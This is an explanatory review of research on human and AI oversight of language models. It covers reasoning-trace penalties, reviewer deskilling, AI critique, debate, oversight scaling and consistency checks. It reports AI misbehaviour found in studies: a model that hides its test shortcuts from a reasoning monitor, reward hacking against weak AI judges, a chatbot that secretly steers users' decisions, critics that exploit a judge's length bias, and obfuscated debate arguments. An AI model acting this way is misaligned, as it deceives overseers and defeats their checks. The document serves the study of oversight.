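Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. People or monitoring programs can read that reasoning and may find problems that the final output doesn't show, such as code that passes its tests by a trick. But training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself can change what the model writes there without changing what it does.

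This happened by accident at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

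If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them by the end. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement while the problem got worse.

In a comparable Google run, the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline, but the evidence is limited because the affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

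The case affects how to read reports that models are becoming more honest. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is a real improvement if the tests detect cheating equally reliably whether or not the model admits it. Tests that rely on admissions could show the same decline when only the model's wording has changed.

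### Why this does not require deception

A model can learn to produce errors that pass review even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. To deceive deliberately, a system would have to somehow register that an answer is false and give it anyway to make someone believe it. Selection during training requires only that reviewers approve some kinds of error more often than others and that training makes approved outputs more common. Those kinds of error will then make up a growing share of the errors that remain. Some moths came to look like tree bark in a similar way, because birds ate the ones that stood out.

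Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why certain traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Such a framework can apply to a habit like citing invented statistics, whether or not the habit serves a goal the model has.

The difference matters when people try to detect the problem. Earlier researchers had built a detector that examines a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on the programs from their own model, and it did little better than chance. Perhaps the model's internal activity was much the same whether its program was right or wrong, so the detector had no difference to pick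 up. It may also have failed for another reason, such as differences between the two models.

Audits also work better against selected errors than against deception. If a model makes mistakes regardless of who is watching, it will make them about as often in an audit as in normal use, and auditors who can establish the ground truth can find them. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognised an audit, and so could mislead safety assessments as well as everyday reviewers.

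The two problems can still overlap. Suppose a model has the information to answer a question correctly, but its raters consistently prefer a different answer. RLHF then rewards the model for giving that answer. A reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model has lost track of the truth or still represents it and says something else.

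## How volume and lack of practice weaken human reviewers

Reviewers also miss errors that they are able to recognise. They may have too little time for each output, or too little practice doing the work themselves to notice what is wrong. Both problems can arise even when an AI system is no more capable than its reviewers and training has not made it more persuasive.

### Less time for each output

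Suppose a programmer has ten hours a week to review colleagues' code and receives 20 changes, so each gets 30 minutes. If the team then starts using AI and the number of changes triples, each gets ten minutes.

How much the catch rate falls depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of errors in 30 minutes, and each ten minutes of reading finds the same fraction of the errors that remain. A ten-minute review then finds only 54%. If one change in ten contains an error, the reviewer used to miss one error every five weeks and now misses almost three a week.

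The reviewer could instead spend 30 minutes on a third of the changes and approve the rest unread. If the reviewer can't guess which changes are risky, this would let through about four errors a week, which is worse. It would be better only if the third they read contained more than about 60% of the errors.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of less thorough review in open-source AI projects on GitHub, where programmers propose each change as a "pull request" and others can comment on individual lines before accepting it. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared early 2024, before coding agents came into use, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor produced 183% more code in the later period.

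| Accepted changes | Share reviewed by a person | Human comments per 1,000 reviewed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 77% | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no sign of AI use | 79% | 1.82 |
| June 2026, signs of AI use | 71% | 1.44 |
| June 2026, high-volume accounts | 20% | 0.80 |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, and the other rows exclude them. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of these accounts' changes. Part of the fall since then comes from new projects entering the sample. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026.

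For everyone else, the share of changes that people reviewed hardly fell, but comments per line dropped by more than half, mostly because the changes got larger. The published figures imply that the average reviewed change with no sign of AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. This is consistent with reviewers giving each change a roughly fixed amount of attention, however long it was.

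Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, because a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add, or leave small complaints to an automatic checker. The line counts include machine-generated files that nobody would read line by line. The method for detecting AI use misses a lot of it, which makes the comparison between changes with and without AI unreliable. Public projects may also differ from the private work of AI laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason to investigate, not as proof that people understand less.

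The evidence about the laboratories themselves is mostly statements by their staff. Bodkin and colleagues quote several from 2026. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and added that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said staff had no real choice but to have one model read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

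Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when Claude completes most of a task from a general request and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. The person can do all three without understanding the code.

The individual remarks don't show how many people work this way, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support an argument. But the speakers are experts who could presumably judge much of this code if they read it, so at least part of the problem they describe is the volume of code rather than its difficulty.

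### Less practice at the work

The other problem is lack of practice, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills fade and the less the operator knows about what is going on. Yet people rely on the operator to step in when the system fails, often in rare situations that demand the most skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents.

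Some people may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four in the other group did not.

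The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to find or fix their errors averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who let the assistant write the code and then asked it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

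An agent that edits the code directly leaves people with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent or with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent met more of the game's requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent submitted games as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood them less. A manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which students were fit to review them.

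In the survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working developers said that with AI they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do, and that they review fewer pull requests. But they reported practically no change in how much they find and fix bugs.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

It is harder to establish whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

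Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that was active only on some days. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

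Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

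| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish decline may have causes other than AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried, in which case the higher volume caused the decline. The study has no data on how long they spent looking, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important.

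The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. A possible sign of this is that even with the AI tool, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The Polish doctors also kept practising without AI. They did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. If AI did cause the decline, it seems more likely to have changed the doctors' attention than to have reduced their knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support may become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

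Pedersen and colleagues think such an effect might fade once doctors stop using AI, since the doctors in their trial had stopped, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. AI also didn't improve those doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched the medical literature, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

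### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents ask for permission before certain actions, such as changing a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. One cause is the number of requests. Another is probably that nearly all are harmless, since people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. People who approve requests without looking at them also get no practice at judging them.

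Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired approvals could then affect how developers train the next system. They call this feedback loop "potential", and the evidence for its four links is uneven:

1. People who supervise agents for a long time check less carefully. Experiments on automation bias show that people accept wrong suggestions, but the evidence of fatigue among users of agents is largely their own accounts.
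2. Developers treat approval as a sign of success and train on it. OpenAI did this with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT. It is an inference that tired users' approvals of agents' actions have shaped a model in the same way.
3. Training on approval makes bad outputs easier to approve. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with human reviewers, though in an unusual training set-up.
4. People then check even less carefully, because the outputs look better. This is also an inference.

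Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that follows the same people and the same model through all four links. Developers could break the loop at the second link by comparing approvals with an independent measure of how well people are checking, such as the share of planted errors they catch.

### Slowing people down and keeping them in practice

Some remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect reduce the number of decisions people face. An organisation can define what an agent may do without asking, and have it present related actions as one batch.

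Other remedies add friction. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or be required to verify something specific before the agent takes a consequential step. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and friction takes time. For the programmer with 60 changes to review in ten hours, five extra minutes on each would take half the week's review time. Friction therefore works best for a few important decisions.

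Mitchell and colleagues recommend preserving skills through regular work without AI and rotation between aided and unaided versions of a task. But the Polish doctors were already alternating between days with and without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Either the fall had another cause or alternating was not enough to prevent it. Unaided practice also takes hours away from review, so an organisation already short of reviewers has to hire more people or accept less output.

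### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test directly whether people in AI research understand the work they approve. Independent auditors working inside an AI laboratory would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and study it before questioning its team for up to about 90 minutes. The team could use AI only to find and display material.

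For every important part of the work, at least one person would have to explain how it behaves and why the team designed it that way. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that. If nobody could give the required explanation, the work would stop, and the laboratory could not release anything that depended on it until the team had filled the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release.

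In a hypothetical example, a team has built software that tests many trained models and selects the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes any test run that stops early. An auditor asks to see the code that does this, but the code instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every change to the software.

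Auditors would see only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 45 audits to reach a 90% chance.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, excluding their initial training, and 150 hours of the laboratory's. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. A large laboratory could easily spare the staff time, but auditors would be harder to find because they need to be as expert as the people they question. The greatest burden on the laboratory might be the delay after a failed audit.

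People could also cram for an audit. Under the plan, auditors try to prevent this by giving little notice, asking follow-up questions and looking for records of what people understood when they approved the work. A team that studies its own system for a week will be better able to repair it, but it will still have approved the work without understanding it, and will probably know no more about the work the auditors didn't choose.

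A pass also doesn't show that the work is safe to use, because an engineer can understand work that is wrong. In another invented example, an engineer gets a suspicious test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The auditors consider this poor science but pass the engineer, who can explain what happened and admits under questioning that the decision was unjustified.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that comprehension audits are untried. They also note that a pilot that found few gaps in staff's understanding of their work could not show whether such gaps were rare or the audits were too weak to expose them.

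### Moving up a level of abstraction

An opposing view is that people have always handed details to machines without losing control. Few programmers read the machine code their compiler produces. Shen and Tamkin mention that accounting software freed people from raw calculation to work on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. On this view, people who direct AI agents are delegating in the same way, the time they spend reading each line is a poor measure of their control, and any skills they lose are ones they no longer need.

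*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking to a loss of comprehension among professional developers, but also finds that a team's shared conventions give developers another way to understand code. Someone who knows that every part of a system follows the same pattern can often predict what an unread part does.

Skills don't always suffer either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and looked for a practice pattern that may indicate AI use. The pattern was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Contests that ban AI may select people who use it to supplement practice rather than replace it, so the result doesn't show that everyone could do the same.

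The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks. A compiler almost always produces a program that does what the source code specifies, so a programmer can learn what the program will do by reading the source. A plain-English request to an agent leaves many decisions open, and rereading the request doesn't reveal how the agent made them. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar reply to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way.

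Moving to higher-level review is therefore safest when lower-level faults show up in what people still check. Good tests can reveal many faults in code that nobody has read, but if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. AI reviewers might find some of the remaining faults.

Compilers also have specialist maintainers who can read the machine code and work out why a compiler produced a faulty program. Most programmers can safely lose that skill because these few people keep it. When agents write software inside a single company, the people who can still understand the code would have to be on the company's own staff, and Selsam's account suggests that even in-house researchers are losing that ability.

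## Aids and substitutes for human judgement

People who can't judge an output directly may still be able to make an easier judgement. They might check a single objection to the output, decide which of two arguments is better, notice that two answers contradict each other, or wait to see what happens. Researchers have built methods around each of these. A method helps only if people can make the easier judgement and that judgement is evidence of whether the output is good.

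### AI critique

In *AI critique*, a model points out flaws in an output and a person checks whether they are real. The person no longer has to find errors unaided, but must still be able to recognise them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assumed that recognising an error is easier than finding it, as when a programmer confirms a bug that somebody else has found.

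In "Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" (Saunders et al., 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries of short texts. Those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more. They also found the intended flaws about 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote better critiques, which suggested that AI critics might keep pace with the systems they check.

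A model can sometimes detect that an answer is bad without describing the flaw. Saunders and colleagues tested whether this gap narrows in larger models and found no clear trend. A person who relies on written critiques learns nothing about flaws that the model detects but doesn't describe.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to find bugs that paid programmers had hidden in ChatGPT's coding answers. Reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than they did. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked from its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They reduced the false reports by deleting many of its comments, but they seldom added their own, so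 CriticGPT had found most of the bugs they caught.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than first rated. Without critiques, a second reviewer marked down only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, and a confident critique may have persuaded some people that there was a problem.

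Newer models can review whole scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best model caught 71 errors and the worst tool caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from differences between systems.

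All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask about the missing statement, but the paper contains no wrong sentence to object to.

The best model made 512 comments on the ten papers. The number of valid comments is unknown, because the papers had flaws of their own and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Verifying each comment for five minutes would take more than four hours per paper. AI critique therefore reduces the work of finding errors but can add a lot of checking, and a reviewer who is short of time may accept the comments without checking them.

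AI critiques can also make reviewers' ratings too similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a machine-learning paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped everyone see the paper's true quality. But if it anchored them, four reviewers added little more than one would have, and they would all miss whatever the critique left out.

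What an AI assistant shows people affects how much they rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an assistant for checking facts in AI outputs. People became more accurate with it, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence, which left them to form their own judgement. This fits the nurse study, in which the AI's prediction had more influence than the data beside it.

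A model can also critique a conversation as it happens. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026), 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to buy, with advice from a chatbot. In half the conversations, the chatbot secretly tried to steer them and succeeded 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker model read the conversation and sent the person private warnings, the success rate fell to 30.4%.

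In honest conversations, however, the warnings cut the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. How much this matters depends on how common manipulation is. If one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, the warnings prevent about 0.35 bad decisions per hundred conversations and spoil about 8.5 good ones. In that case, they are worth having only if a manipulated decision does at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled one. The warnings may do less harm than this suggests, because some of the decisions counted as spoiled were sensible. For instance, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder often offered to upload the files it needed.

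### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate*. The models take turns making short statements, and each earns reward by convincing the judge. The hope is that lying will lose because the opponent will expose it.

A debate between two models could help a judge who can't check the whole answer. Suppose one model claims that a 500-step calculation gives a certain result, and the other says the result is wrong. The first model states the value it got halfway through. If the other model disputes that value, the error must be in the first half; otherwise it must be in the second. They keep halving the disputed part, and after about nine rounds a single step remains, which is all the judge has to check.

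Irving and colleagues compared debate with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can quickly check a short proof can settle any problem in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In their first experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only six. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

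In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate helps human judges. Two models argued about a question on a story that they had read and the judge had not. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. Khan and colleagues also ran tests with AI judges, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made the judge less accurate.

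This was a favourable case for debate because the judges' only handicap was not having seen the text, which the debaters could quote. A programmer reviewing difficult code can see all of it and may still not understand it. Later studies used questions that judges found hard for other reasons, and the gains from debate were smaller.

| Study | Before and after debate | Before and after one adviser |
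|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The COVID-19 study is Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The other is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which included 507 people in five experiments. The judges in its debate experiment started below 50%, partly because about half the participants held a false belief about the topic, and ended only a little better than guessing. Each group had about a hundred people or fewer, so the final nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

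These gains are real but too small for high-stakes inspection. Suppose a reviewer aided by debate catches 70% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 30% of good ones. In the earlier worked example, the check is then worth about −2.3 per output, so switching the system off would still be better.

Pooling judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had each read a debate, giving more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. People who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. An organisation that has an expert could accept the confident verdicts and send the expert the rest.

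The single advisers in both studies may have been a weak comparison. The researchers told each one which answer to defend, so it was wrong half the time, and a real assistant would usually be right more often. But the COVID-19 study does show that a misleading adviser can sway people, since only 49% of judges who began with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued against it. A second adviser arguing the other side gives people a reason to resist, which is consistent with the benefit Recchia and colleagues saw when people read arguments for both sides of a question the model got wrong.

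Developers would also like to use AI judges, since people can't read enough debates to train a model. The results with AI judges are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. They had a model solve coding or logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without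 checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that human reviewers would also gain little from a critic who knows no more than they do, or from repeating a critic's claims without checking them.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit of debate, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For checking finished outputs, debate may therefore be a form of AI critique that uses more computation than it needs to.

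Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge as the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. They then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

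In early runs, the critic also exploited the judge's bias towards length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. A word limit fixed this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the players. People have different weaknesses from an AI judge, so a critic trained with human judges would need different restrictions.

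Debate also has a theoretical weakness called the *obfuscated argument*. In the 500-step calculation, the honest model knew which half contained the error. But a dishonest model might build a long argument that its opponent believes is wrong without knowing where. The opponent can't direct the judge to the faulty step, and each step looks fine by itself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by having the opponent estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives simpler rules with stronger guarantees. Both work only for "sufficiently stable" problems, which roughly means that slightly wrong estimates of the individual claims don't overturn the conclusion. A long computer program often isn't stable in this sense, because one wrong character can change what it does.

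### When the overseer is much weaker

Critique and debate both need the overseer to keep up with the AI in some way. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the success rate of oversight falls as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. AI models played both roles.

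The measurements use *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in the game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability. In the theory of Engels and colleagues, the game rating stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slope can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

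This makes it possible to work out whether a chain of overseers would help, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally capable, and the system it must oversee is 800 points more capable than the Guard. If one point of general ability adds one point in the game for both, the Guard succeeds in a single step 9% of the time. With two equal steps, each succeeds 50% of the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps raise the overall chance to 33%, the best possible in this example, but eight lower it to 27%, because every step must succeed.

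Engels and colleagues fitted their theory to four games and estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps when the system was 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
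| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge who tossed a coin would pick the true side 50% of the time, while an overseer who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows, with debate levelling off at about 50%.

In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage, so improving the judge helps. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, capability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. The stronger attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding their faults.

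The percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The models were following instructions to misbehave, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, no people acted as overseers, and success over several steps is an extrapolation from single games. The more durable finding is that the same gap in general ability can be harmless in one task and hopeless in another, so people need to measure its effect on each kind of oversight they plan to rely on.

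### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI overseer can also fail because it is too similar to the system it checks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' answers overlap beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy.

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, over five times as many as by chance. The earlier formula for two human reviewers with correlated misses uses the same arithmetic. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gave and with what confidence.

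Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade other models' written answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%. Using a judge from a different company therefore isn't enough if the two models share misconceptions.

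They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If this continues, AI judges will increasingly miss the same errors that people miss. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and in Litvak's newer test, different systems still found quite different errors. Carro and colleagues also found a benefit from variety. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different AI models from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model.

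An organisation that uses AI reviewers can measure this overlap itself by testing them on outputs with known errors. It should choose the reviewer that catches most of what the others miss, even if another has a better overall score.

### Consistency checks

People can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. In a *consistency check*, a person asks a system two or more questions whose answers must satisfy a rule, and looks for answers that break it. The person has to judge only whether the rule is valid.

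Fluri and colleagues, who tested whether a chess engine's own best moves changed its ratings, also used the symmetry of the board. Direction matters in chess only because pawns move one way and castling needs the king and rook on particular squares. In a position with no pawns and no castling, you can turn the board 90 degrees without changing who is winning.

Suppose an engine rates such a position at +0.6 for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), and rates the rotated position at −0.2. Both positions have the same true value, but the ratings differ by 0.8, so at least one must be wrong by 0.4 or more, whatever the true value is. Anyone who knows the rules can establish this, even if they play much worse than the engine.

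When Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected 200,000 random positions, the engine's ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them, or about 180. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. When the engine searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, contradictions became three to seven times rarer but still occurred.

The same idea works outside games. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail and found that it was sometimes more likely to grant it to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

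A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If an engine rated every position at 0, its ratings would be consistent but useless. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of surviving the group stage is consistent even if the team's best players are all injured. Consistency checks are especially likely to miss mistakes that stem from a general misunderstanding. For example, KataGo would presumably have misjudged the ring attack in much the same way if the board had been rotated.

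A failed consistency check also doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the reviewer has to withhold both or find more evidence. Valid consistency rules are harder to find outside games and arithmetic. For example, changing a patient's name shouldn't change the diagnosis, but changing the patient's age may rightly change it, and the reviewer needs medical knowledge to tell a contradiction from a sensible adjustment.

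### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can guarantee that an argument is correct even if no person has followed it. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. He also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

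Unfamiliar ideas like that are hard for reviewers to judge, as move 37 was for Go commentators, but a formal proof can be checked without anyone deciding whether the construction looks plausible. The proof breaks the argument into tiny steps, each of which must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. Lean checks every step and would reject any where the AI had made a mistake or tried to cheat. People have to trust the small core program that does the final checking and the computer it runs on, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

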